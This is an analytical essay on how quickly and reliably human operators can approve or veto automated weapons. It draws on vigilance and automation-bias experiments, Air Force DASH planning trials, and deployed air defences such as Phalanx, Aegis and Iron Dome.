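A sailor who holds a veto over an automatic gun spends most of the watch waiting. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed contacts, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test to find out. For two hours, people watched a pointer step round a blank dial once a second and pressed a key when it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened twelve times each half hour. Mackworth reported in 1948 that his subjects missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and around a quarter after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

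An automatic gun can sound an alarm when it finds a target, so its operator, unlike Mackworth's subjects, doesn't have to notice a faint signal. But an operator with a veto also has to notice when the gun has picked the wrong target, which triggers no alarm. Even an operator who responds to an alarm at once needs time to understand what is happening.

Most experiments on how quickly people catch up when they take over from automation come from research on automated cars. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take the wheel back from the automation when there was no emergency, which took them about 2 to 26 seconds. Drivers can take the wheel before they understand the traffic, and Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured that understanding separately. Their 34 participants watched 1- to 20-second video clips of a three-lane road and then placed the surrounding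 cars on a map. Participants' accuracy about the cars' positions stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, but their accuracy about the cars' speeds was still improving at 20 seconds.

Trained operators may read a radar display faster than drivers read a road. But if catching up took them even 7 seconds, they would use about a third of the fast missile's 20-second window, and all of the 6-second one, before starting to decide. A crew that has followed the track from the beginning doesn't have to catch up, so a person who helps with each step may be able to veto faster than one the machine alerts only at the end.

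### Several weapons at once

For *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004), Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, had 42 Navy subjects supervise several simulated Tactical Tomahawks and redirect them when orders changed. The Tactical Tomahawk was a new version of a cruise missile that an operator could send to a different target in flight. The subjects also received questions from a superior in a chat window, such as how many targets the missiles had already destroyed. Cummings used their response times as a measure of how busy they were.

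Workload rose and performance fell as the number of missiles grew and the scenarios became more complex. The size of this effect is less certain, because a later test in which 42 University of Virginia students handled 8, 12 or 16 missiles didn't confirm the earlier estimates.

Cummings also found that many subjects answered every chat message before turning to an urgent retargeting problem, although she had told them repeatedly that redirecting missiles came first and chat came last. Those who were still typing ten seconds after the retargeting alert had lower overall scores. The correlation was moderate, at −0.29, and Cummings calls the analysis exploratory because it was not part of the original design. The result does suggest that a crew can lose much of the short time it has to act even when nobody finds the decision itself difficult.

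An experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came closer to comparing approval with veto. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, gave one operator four simulated armed drones and a list of targets to destroy within a limited time. They tested four levels of automation and two rates at which plans changed. At the highest level, which engineers call management by exception, the operator could only veto.

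This veto arrangement gave the best results on several measures, but it also led drones to destroy friendly targets more often. In an exercise that awards points for targets hit, veto could score much higher than the alternatives even if no real commander would accept the friendly losses.

Performance was worst at the level where the computer predicted when the operator would become overloaded and suggested ways to avoid it. Mitchell and colleagues had expected this to help. Instead, operators saw the predictions on a timeline and tried to perfect the whole schedule for all four drones, when they should have fixed only the next few minutes. The extra work took up time the aid was meant to save, and it overwhelmed them.

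Mitchell and colleagues also measured how long the drones waited for the operator. Most of the waiting happened because the operator hadn't yet realised that a drone needed attention. Less of it came from drones queuing while the operator dealt with another, or from the time spent giving instructions. Faster controls would do little to reduce this delay, and the researchers concluded that it puts a clear upper limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise.

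Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) also had single operators supervise several simulated drones, but found some clear advantages for approval over both veto and manual control. The results depended heavily on the other conditions. The two experiments used different tasks, so they don't settle which arrangement performs better in general. The friendly-target results in the MIT experiment better support the narrower claim that an operator with a veto may fail to use it in time.

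### Accepting bad advice

Human approval protects against a machine's mistakes only if the operator sometimes rejects them. Automation bias can lead an operator to miss something because the machine didn't report it (an error of omission) or to act on a wrong recommendation (an error of commission).

In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999, students monitored gauges in a simple simulated flight, some with a computer aid and some without. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students using it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, about 65% of responses followed the aid, although the students had learned that the gauges were always right.

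Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the question in a military setting, with a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as its tail shape. An "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and most respondents could change their answer. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% among those with the least knowledge and experience of AI. It peaked at 25% among people with a little more background and fell to 16% among those with the most.

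Switching is an imperfect measure of bias, because switching to a correct answer is desirable. The respondents also had good reason to doubt themselves, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds without time pressure, hardly better than guessing. They switched more in the harder rounds, but those rounds could differ in both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure.

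The same researchers and a colleague at West Point have since run the test on people who will command soldiers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at the US Military Academy, tested in May 2025, with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were also aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where respondents could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages are of all trials in those rounds, including those in which the AI was right. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates, adjusted for differences between the groups, were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

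Cadets also paid more attention than the public group to how well tested the adviser was. They switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser, whether AI or human, as extensively tested rather than still in testing. The public group made almost no distinction.

Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain the difference but don't claim to have proved it. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% right in practice against 52% for the public. The researchers adjusted for this, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public survey also dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets knew more about AI.

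The paper also reports the opposite mistake, with both groups rejecting correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. However, people counted as following the advice only if they changed their answer, and the trial totals roughly match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. The 45% therefore probably includes many trials in which people agreed with the AI from the start and had no reason to switch.

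Cadets gave way to bad advice far less often than participants in a slightly older experiment on simulated drone strikes. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 participants eight images one after another, for 650 milliseconds each, with a symbol on each marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot gave a random opinion, and participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

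The robot told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. When it disagreed with them, they still reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but only 53.8% of their final answers were right after the robot disagreed.

"Overtrust" is a fair description of the result, but listening to the robot wasn't obviously foolish. Participants were unsure of their own memory, and nobody told them how accurate the robot was or whether they had been right. They also couldn't check the image because the symbol was no longer on the screen, whereas cadets in the easier rounds still had visible features to check. I think this difference explains much of the gap between 58% and 8%, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

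Direct evidence on time pressure comes from outside the military. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both photographs showed the same person. Participants answered, saw a simulated face-recognition system's verdict, and answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

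| Viewing time | Trials in which people changed their verdict | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 17.7% | 77.6% |
| 5 seconds | 17.0% | 79.3% |
| 10 seconds | 14.8% | 79.8% |

People relied on the system more when they had seen the faces for less time, and this mostly helped them. Across all conditions, their accuracy rose from 65.3% before the system's advice to 78.9% after it. But always agreeing with the system would have produced only 77 errors per thousand pairs, while people who used it as an adviser made about 211. They often overruled it when it was right and failed to catch many of its mistakes.

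Hua and colleagues expected people in a hurry to accept more of the system's errors, but found no significant increase. However, the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed an increase. Confidence made a visible difference. When the system was wrong, people changed their answer to match it in 33% of the trials where they had been guessing and 6.7% of those where they had been definite.

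*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, found a similar split. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it appeared to make it more severe, because people gave the AI's wrong answers more weight. It also seems to matter whether people have time before or after they see the advice. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on emergency medicine, cites studies in which people relied more on AI if they had little time to look at a case before seeing its advice, and followed it less blindly if they had enough time afterwards. If a weapon's operator has ten seconds, the designer therefore has to decide how many of them should come before the recommendation appears. Showing it immediately leaves more time to check it, but the operator then has no independent view to compare it with.

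*Deciphering Automation Transparency*, by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, found that people managing simulated uncrewed vehicles decided faster and more accurately when the system recommended an option. Extra information about the options improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it. But the face-matching result shows that a person can make an accurate system perform worse, so requiring human approval can reduce accuracy. That system's accuracy was known for a fixed set of photographs, however, while a weapon may meet targets unlike anything in its tests.

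### Fear, fatigue and rare events

Nobody in these experiments was in danger. The West Point cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course, and Holbrook's participants knew that the missile was imaginary. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, a study of face recognition in Italy, set a time limit to standardise the task. It notes that real operators there usually have no strict limit but work under the pressure of knowing what their decisions may do to someone. An air-defence crew can face that pressure and a strict time limit at once.

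Fear could change the results in either direction, since a frightened operator might fire sooner to protect the ship or might freeze. *From 911 to Hospital* describes research in which stress narrows attention, makes thinking less flexible and can lead people to delay or to reject a correct solution. Military training tries to make the response automatic, which should help when the attack resembles those in training but may hurt when it doesn't.

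Fatigue is easier to study, but the usual experiments are too short to show much of it. Mackworth's watch lasted two hours and the West Point survey took about twelve minutes. A crew at sea may stand watches for months, with broken sleep and many false alarms.

Experimenters need many errors for their statistics, so they make the advice wrong half the time or pack many targets into an hour, whereas a fielded system may be right for months. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varies. Tests with frequent machine errors may therefore make operators look more alert than they would be on a ship where little happens.

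A good result in a small test cannot rule out a dangerous error rate. If operators judge 300 harmless contacts and never approve a wrong shot, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a crew that meets 50 such contacts a day would fire on one every two days on average.

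## Trials that compare machines with people

Armed forces have also run their own trials, with pilots and officers instead of students, and the headline result is usually that the machine was faster. "Faster" can refer to any of three times. The time to compute an answer ends when the software produces something. The time to a correct answer ends when someone has checked that the answer is usable. The time to an authorised action ends when someone with the authority to approve the action does so. Press accounts often report the time to compute an answer as though it were the time to an authorised action.

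### Dogfights in simulators and in the air

In August 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams had built software to fly a simulated F-16 in close combat, using only guns. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot, who wore a virtual-reality headset, and beat him 5–0.

The program was faster at steering and aiming. It could keep its gun aimed at the pilot's aircraft during head-on passes that lasted only a moment, a form of attack that Air Force training rules forbid because the aircraft might collide. But the simulator also gave the program the exact position and speed of its opponent, which the pilot had to judge by eye. The 5–0 score therefore reflects both quicker reactions and better information. The trial did not test identifying a target or deciding whether to shoot,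 because the only other aircraft was the enemy.

DARPA and the Air Force later flew AI agents in the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board. In September 2023 the X-62A manoeuvred against an F-16 flown by a human pilot, and the two came within about 600 metres of each other. When the agencies announced the flights the following April, they said the safety pilots had not needed to take over, but they didn't say who had won.

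The 2026 flights tested other skills. In February, Lockheed Martin announced that an agent had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres (Army Recognition, *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI*, 2026). In April, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with mission systems upgrades*, US Air Force, 2026). Lockheed Martin, which supplied both the agent and the sensor, reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, all against a crewed T-38 jet (*Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept*, 2026). Its announcement gives no reaction times and doesn't compare the agent with a human pilot flying the same intercepts. The tests show that software can fly a fighter on real sensor data, which AlphaDogfight did not. But an intercept here meant flying into a suitable position, so the tests don't measure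 how quickly the software could decide to fire.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has published more figures about a slower kind of work. Between April 2025 and July 2026 it ran at least five two-week experiments, most of them under the name DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Programmers wrote software for battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces from a control room, and the battle managers tried it in a simulated war. Four companies took part in the first round and six in each of the next three, along with a team of the Air Force's own programmers. These are the main figures that officers gave afterwards:

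| Round | Task | People without the software | With the software | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | List the possible actions towards an object | No time given | Average decision time seven times shorter | About as many as people made |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose a weapon for a target | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | About as many as people made; one tool about 70% valid |
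| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan a whole course of action | About 19 minutes, 48% valid | Under a minute | Best tool 97% valid |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | 50 to 60 minutes for one tasking | Five or six taskings in that time | No figure given |

Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that battle managers in the first round went through a scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. Everyone used the software second, so some of the seven-fold gain may come from practice. A group that used the usual tools both times would have shown how much, but Henley mentions none.

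The second round produced several incompatible measures of speed, which nobody has publicly reconciled. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the software took 8 seconds to produce a set of options and people took 16 minutes, which makes the software 120 times faster. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) divided each time by the number of options and calculated that the software was 400 times faster per option. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said "sixteen-fold" in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). An airman in the same article put the unaided time at about 10 minutes, compared with Claude's 16.

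Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). A battle manager with three minutes for each problem could look at 18 solutions, spending ten seconds on each. Generating the other 280 or so is useful only if the software ranks the solutions well enough that nobody needs to review the rest.

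Some of the fast output was unusable. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives Claude's example of a plan that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. An operator in a hurry could easily miss an error like that because the rest of the plan looks sensible. One company's tool gave valid recommendations about 70% of the time, although Ohlund said that a single fix would have raised the figure above 90%. The Department of War also reported that the software was about as accurate as the people, which can be true despite these errors because people working under pressure produce bad plans too.

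The most striking comparison came from DASH 3, where 97% of the best tool's options were valid, against 48% of the people's. Henley gives these figures with little qualification in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, but Ohlund qualified them considerably in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and gave them an hour. The participants also had to absorb about 20 pages of unfamiliar data, because the real performance figures are classified. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

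The best tool's developers had also reworked the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form it could use, and the "under a minute" doesn't include that preparation time. The 48% is therefore a poor estimate of how often experienced planners fail at familiar work, and the 97% describes one tool out of seven, after careful preparation. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

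DASH 3 also does not show that the developers had solved the problem with clouds. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers announced its effects themselves, for instance by closing an airfield. A tool could score well in this test without being able to identify which weapons work in which conditions.

The 2026 rounds have added little that outsiders can check. MASH linked tools from different companies, so that one tool's output became the next one's input. This makes accuracy more important. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and none corrects another's mistakes, the final plan is sound only about 73% of the time. The figure of five or six taskings comes from one captain quoted in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. He was comparing the tool with his team's performance a week earlier, when the team had less practice. In DefenseScoop's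 *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund described the data analysis as still "ongoing". For the July round, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* mentions quantitative data but gives no times or validity rates.

### Adding the time to check and approve

DASH 3 gives enough figures to show how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose that each attempt produces one option, and that it takes the software one minute and people 19. Someone then spends 5 minutes checking the option, and starts again if it fails. Once an option passes, a commander takes 15 minutes to approve it. The 5 and 15 minutes are invented for illustration, and the rest comes from the trial. If producing an option takes $t$ minutes, checking it takes $c$, approval takes $a$ and a share $q$ of options are valid, the average time to an authorised action is

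$$\frac{t+c}{q} + a.$$

| | Software | People | Software's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to compute an answer | 1 min | 19 min | 19 times |
| Time to a correct answer | 6.2 min | 50 min | 8 times |
| Time to an authorised action | 21.2 min | 65 min | 3 times |

Much of the remaining advantage comes from accuracy. If the software's options had been valid only 48% of the time, its lead in reaching a correct answer would fall from eightfold to fourfold. Faster computing would make little difference, because cutting the software's run time from one minute to one second would save only about a minute out of 21.

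The published gains were also smaller when the measured time included a person using the software, as in DASH 1 and MASH, where the gain was five to seven times. In DASH 2, officers timed the software's output and reported gains of 16 to 120 times, without dividing by the number of options. The tasks differed, so this is only a rough comparison. None of these figures includes the time for a senior commander's approval, which some of the plans would need. Ohlund explained after MASH that a battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation and prepares the options for a general.

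Faster planning can also leave people more time to decide, as faster tracking does for a ship's crew. With a 30-minute deadline, people who spend 19 minutes producing a plan have 11 left to check and approve it, but they have 29 if software produces it in one minute. The DASH results are a reason to automate the search for options, but not the approval, unless the enemy leaves too little time for a person to check the options.

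### From sensor to shooter

The US Army has made similar claims about the time from finding a target to engaging it. The best-known figure comes from Project Convergence, an exercise in the Arizona desert in 2020. Satellites and drones looked for targets, and software processed the data and recommended which weapon should fire. Army leaders said this cut the sensor-to-shooter time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds.

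The Army ran the exercise, chose the targets and reported the times itself. Most of the saving probably came from replacing radio calls and retyped coordinates with direct data links, which can be done without changing who decides to fire. The Army's figure doesn't show how much of the 20 seconds a person spent on that decision. The decision is easy on a test range because the organisers have put the targets there and kept everyone else away.

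In 2024, a member of the targeting team in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps gave Bloomberg an estimate that comes closer to measuring the time to an authorised action. He thought he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour using Maven, a Pentagon system that picks out possible targets in images and other data, compared with 30 without it. That would cut the time for each approval from two minutes to 45 seconds, making him less than three times as fast. This is one person's estimate, and it doesn't measure how many approvals were correct. Forty-five seconds may be too short to catch a bad recommendation, especially given automation bias.

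### Conditions the trials left out

Most of what the public knows about DASH comes from the people running it. Henley works in public affairs for the Air Force wing that includes the host squadron, and Ohlund, who supplied many of the numbers, leads the programme. An Air Force research unit, the 711th Human Performance Wing, collected the data on operators in DASH 2, so the companies were not simply grading their own products. But the Air Force has not named the companies, so outsiders can't tell whether the tool that scored 97% did as well in a later round.

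The scenarios included some legal and moral limits. In DASH 1 the software had to consider which actions were permissible as well as which were possible, and the organisers of the July 2026 round changed the rules of engagement during play. DefenseScoop lists risk to civilians among the things battle managers weigh when they choose a weapon. However, none of the published results counts the simulated civilians a plan would have killed, so a plan might be judged "viable and tactically valid" and still cause more harm to civilians than the law allows.

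The accounts also don't describe any enemy trying to deceive the software. In DASH 3, people and programs worked from the same briefing, which the organisers had written to be accurate. Ohlund attributed the machines' success partly to memory, because people forgot or misremembered details that the best tools retained. In a war, some of those details would be false, including some planted by the enemy. A program that uses everything it receives would use the false reports too, unless its developers had designed it to check for them. Experienced officers might be better at spotting a report that doesn't fit, or they might be fooled just as often, but none of these trials tested this.

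## How deployed defences divide the work

Defences against missiles and rockets are much further along than the planning tools in the Air Force's trials. The US Navy installed its first Phalanx in 1980, and armed forces now have guns, missile batteries and tanks that can detect, track and destroy an incoming weapon while the crew only watches. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Phalanx, Aegis, Patriot and Harpy-type munitions as systems that can, under defined conditions, attack targets without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. It also points out that political debate has often treated such weapons as something still to come.

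The crew's share of the work depends on the system and on the mode they choose:

| System | What the machine does | What the crew does | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, a ship's close-in gun | Finds, tests, tracks and shoots at fast approaching objects, then checks for a hit | Approves in manual mode, can veto in automatic mode | 11 to 33 seconds inside its search radar's range |
| Aegis, a combat system for whole ships | Tracks more than 100 objects, ranks threats and guides missiles | Writes rules in advance, then approves or can veto | 9 to 20 seconds for a ballistic missile, minutes for some other threats |
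| Patriot, a land-based missile system | Sorts tracks into aircraft and types of missile, and prepares launchers | Approves in manual and semi-automatic modes, can veto in automatic mode | Seconds for a ballistic missile, about a minute in one 2003 engagement |
| Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets | Predicts where each rocket will land, ignores those that will miss, and plans the interception | Accepts or overrides the plan | About 15 seconds for rockets from the nearest launch sites |
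| Counter-rocket guns | Predict a shell's path, sound alarms and aim | Clears or holds fire | Usually well under a minute |
| Trophy, a tank's protection system | Detects a grenade or missile, works out whether it will hit, and shoots at it | Switches the system on or off beforehand | Under a second at close range |

Some of these times are calculations and others are crews' recollections, so they are only a rough guide.

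### Guns and missiles at sea

Phalanx's search radar reaches about five nautical miles, or 9.3 km. The slow missile in the earlier calculation covers that distance in 33 seconds and the fast one in 11. The gun's computer measures each contact's speed and course and checks whether it is approaching the ship fast enough to be a threat. According to public descriptions, this test uses only the contact's motion, and the gun sends no identification query. If the contact passes the test, a tracking radar locks on, the computer calculates an aim point and the gun fires. The radar then tracks both the target and the bullets, and the computer corrects the aim by the gap between them. The US Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* lists the last steps as target destruction, kill assessment and cease fire.

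According to the US Navy's *MK 15* (2021), the gun holds 1,550 rounds and fires 4,500 a minute at missiles and aircraft. It can therefore fire for about 21 seconds before someone has to reload it, and a burst at a false target uses up some of that time.

In automatic mode the gun goes through the whole cycle by itself, and the crew can only order it to hold fire. In manual mode the gun runs the same threat test and shows a "recommend fire" signal, and an operator then presses the button. The mode determines whether a person has to agree, but the gun does most of the identifying in both. Operators have very little basis for agreeing or refusing if they have only the signal, though watching the contact on other sensors may give them good grounds.

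Official statements don't always make clear which arrangement a navy uses. Lord Astor told the British Parliament in 2014 that with a few defensive systems, such as Phalanx, a person does not acquire the target but must authorise weapons release (Bode and Watts, *Meaning-less Human Control*, 2021). Authorising release could mean approving each burst, or switching the gun to automatic and leaving it there.

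Aegis runs a whole ship's defences, and the US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as automated "from detection to kill". Its modes range from manual to automatic. In the semi-automatic modes between them, the computer recommends and the crew fires. In the automatic modes, the system launches at any track that meets its criteria unless someone stops it. The crew writes those criteria beforehand, as rules the Navy calls doctrine. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for naval manuals, refers to people entering doctrine by hand to adjust and select the ship's automatic reactions. A rule might cover any track in one sector that flies below 30 metres, moves faster than 250 m/s and gives no friendly reply. An officer can spend an hour on that rule in port and test it against known air traffic.

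A captain also decides how close the ship is to being able to fire. The Federation of American Scientists' *Weapon Posture 1*, a copy of a Navy training slide that refers to guidance from 1994, describes a posture in which the fire-control system may track and engage automatically "at command discretion". According to a note on the slide, someone still has to take further steps before any weapon can fire.

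### Missiles, guns and tanks on land

Patriot has a harder sorting job than Phalanx because it defends against aircraft as well as missiles. Its software classifies each track by its flight path, where it came from, and whether it keeps to the routes laid down for friendly aircraft. In semi-automatic mode, the operators make the firing decisions with the computer's help. Bode and Watts report that in automatic mode, the battery can fire without further human action once an operator has put it into a ready state, and that the crew has a few seconds to stop it. They also quote a description in which the final launch still needs a person, and they don't reconcile the two accounts.

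American forces used Patriot's automatic mode to defend against ballistic missiles in both wars against Iraq. After Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, new rules required crews to get specific authorisation from the air force's control authority before engaging any target. The rules made aircraft safer, but John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army, thought they "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile leaves too little time to ask.

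Iron Dome's computer predicts where each rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground, which saves an interceptor costing tens of thousands of dollars each time. People have to draw the defended areas beforehand and decide how much error to allow. If the predicted landing point were typically off by 200 metres in either direction, a rocket predicted to land 400 metres outside a town would still have about a 2% chance of hitting it. A wider margin protects the town better but uses up interceptors faster, so somebody has to weigh lives against the risk of running out in the next barrage. They can make that decision long before an attack.

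According to most public accounts, an Iron Dome operator normally approves the launch, although the system could work without that approval. A more sceptical 2012 Human Rights Watch report, which Bode and Watts quote, described any human role in such defences as accepting or overriding the computer's plan within seconds.

The US Army put Phalanx guns on trailers to protect bases from mortar bombs. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* explains that software predicts the bomb's path, ranks the targets, sounds the alarms and passes data to the gun. Operators usually had to clear the gun to fire, because helicopters and transport aircraft use the same airspace. The crew only has to check whether a friendly aircraft is in the way, which is much quicker than identifying the mortar bomb.

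A tank crew has no time to approve each interception. Trophy, which the Israeli army first used in combat in 2011, has small radars around the vehicle that detect an incoming grenade or missile. Its computer works out whether the projectile will hit and, if so, fires a burst of metal fragments at it. The crew can only switch Trophy on or off beforehand. The system can also tell the crew where the shot came from, but the crew decides whether to shoot back, which is the part of the fight most likely to kill someone.

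### What crews did in the Red Sea

From October 2023 the Houthi movement in Yemen fired drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles at ships in the Red Sea, giving American crews their most air defence practice in decades. The destroyer Carney engaged Houthi weapons 51 times in a deployment of nearly eight months. In May 2024 its captain, Jeremy Robertson, told reporters how the crew responded to a ballistic missile (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). They asked whether the missile was coming towards them and whether they could reach it, then made sure that nobody was out on deck. He said the whole process took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds".

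These questions are all narrow, and a crew can answer them quickly from a radar track or a call to the deck. Nobody had to work out whose missile it was. Robertson's figure therefore fits the laboratory evidence that people can act within such times when they recognise the situation, but it provides little evidence of how long they would need to identify an aircraft. It is also a captain's estimate after the event, and he didn't specify whether it included the interceptor's flight. He said he needed complete confidence in his officers, the watch teams and the systems that detect such missiles.

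An officer in the combat information centre of another destroyer, the Gravely, said "We could have seconds, or we could have minutes". Bertrand, who visited the ship for *Inside the US Navy’s frontline fight against the Houthis*, also reported that in January 2024 a missile came within a mile of it before the Phalanx shot it down. At 280 m/s the missile would have been about six seconds from impact, too close for anyone to start identifying it. Either the gun was already in automatic mode, or someone who had been following the missile only had to press a button. Bertrand doesn't say which, or why the ship's longer-range weapons hadn't stopped the missile earlier, and the Navy was still investigating. The incident is good evidence that a ship may need a defence that can finish an engagement in a few seconds, but it doesn't show whether that defence has to fire without approval.

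Even so, the crews kept a good deal of control. Ziezulewicz (2025) interviewed serving and retired officers for *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships*. Ten to 20 sailors sit in the combat centre under a tactical action officer, and some of them approve firing orders. When an unknown object appears, the officer often selects it on the screen and checks it, which the crews call "hook and look". One former destroyer captain described a track at 10,000 feet, heading towards the carrier at 340 knots, which he would first guess was a friendly F/A-18. But if an enemy drone is flying lower on the same bearing and at the same range, the radar or the sailors can swap the two labels, so the crew has to check again.

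He thought this was hard with a couple of aircraft and "very, very hard" with 15 aircraft plus missiles and drones. Sand and heat in the air also produced false tracks, which appeared to approach the ship at 780 knots and then vanished. Sailors delete so many of these that they might one day delete the track of a real missile. The ships share tracks over a data network, and an officer on one ship can impose a label on an object even if another crew disagrees. In December 2024, a cruiser in the Red Sea shot down a friendly F/A-18.

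A serving officer told Ziezulewicz that missiles were easy to identify by their speed and launch point, but "all these drones just act like airplanes." A propeller drone at 60 m/s takes nearly eight minutes to cover the 27.6 km to the ship in the earlier example. The crew has far longer to respond than it would to a missile, but may still be less sure what it is shooting at. Robertson's crew also found some targets predictable enough to engage with the ship's five-inch gun, which saved missiles. A slow target gives a crew more time to identify it and choose a cheaper weapon.

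### Guns and interceptors against drones

The defences against small drones that armies fielded in 2025 and 2026 automate different parts of the engagement. The US Army bought more Israeli SMASH rifle sights in 2025. A soldier picks a drone, locks the sight onto it and holds the trigger, and the sight releases the shot when its computer predicts a hit. The soldier still has to identify the target, much as the crew of a wartime gun director chose which aircraft to engage.

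Merops, which Poland and Romania began to field in late 2025, sends a small interceptor drone after the attacker. Its crew chooses the target and launches the interceptor, which can steer itself if jamming cuts the radio link. The crew then can't call off the interceptor during the last part of the flight, though it has already approved the target. Ukraine's Sky Sentinel, a machine-gun turret made public in 2025, is described by its developers as more automated, able to find, track and shoot at drones with almost no human help. The developers have an interest in selling the weapon or getting it funded, and public accounts include no count of mistaken shots.

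Some of these engagements leave little time to react. If soldiers first notice a quadcopter 400 metres away and it flies at 40 m/s, they have ten seconds, and several may arrive together. But speed and height don't identify a small drone the way they identify a sea-skimming missile. Both sides fly similar models, few carry identification equipment, and birds can look much the same on radar. Over a front line, a wrong shot may destroy only a friendly drone, which makes automatic fire easier to justify. Near an airport, the same turret could hit a helicopter, and its stray bullets could hit people on the ground.

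### Bode and Watts on operators as supervisors

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who study international relations, think that air defences have already changed what governments accept as human control. They catalogued 28 systems that at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are short-range guns and missiles, including Phalanx and Pantsir; eleven defend wider areas, including Patriot and Iron Dome; and six defend against ballistic missiles, including Aegis in its missile-defence role. They chose systems to cover all three types, the leading producers and the period from the 1970s onwards, and to include some that others consider unproblematic and some that had shot down airliners. They left out vehicle protection systems such as Trophy.

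Each entry covers the system's history, upgrades, targets and automated functions, along with two proxies for human control. The first is response time, which is how long the system takes in automatic mode to engage a target after detecting it. The second is how many targets it can track and engage at once. Five short-range systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper gun and the Russian Pantsir, have a reported response time of around six seconds. Russia's S-400 takes 9 to 10 seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can deliberate about a target and call off the shot that quickly.

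The figures come from manufacturers' brochures, defence ministries, think tanks and the press. Bode and Watts warn that manufacturers may exaggerate, that the meaning of "autonomous" varies between brochures, and that crews' operating rules are mostly secret. A system with an automatic mode may also spend little time in it. Bode and Watts therefore call the entries indicative rather than definite.

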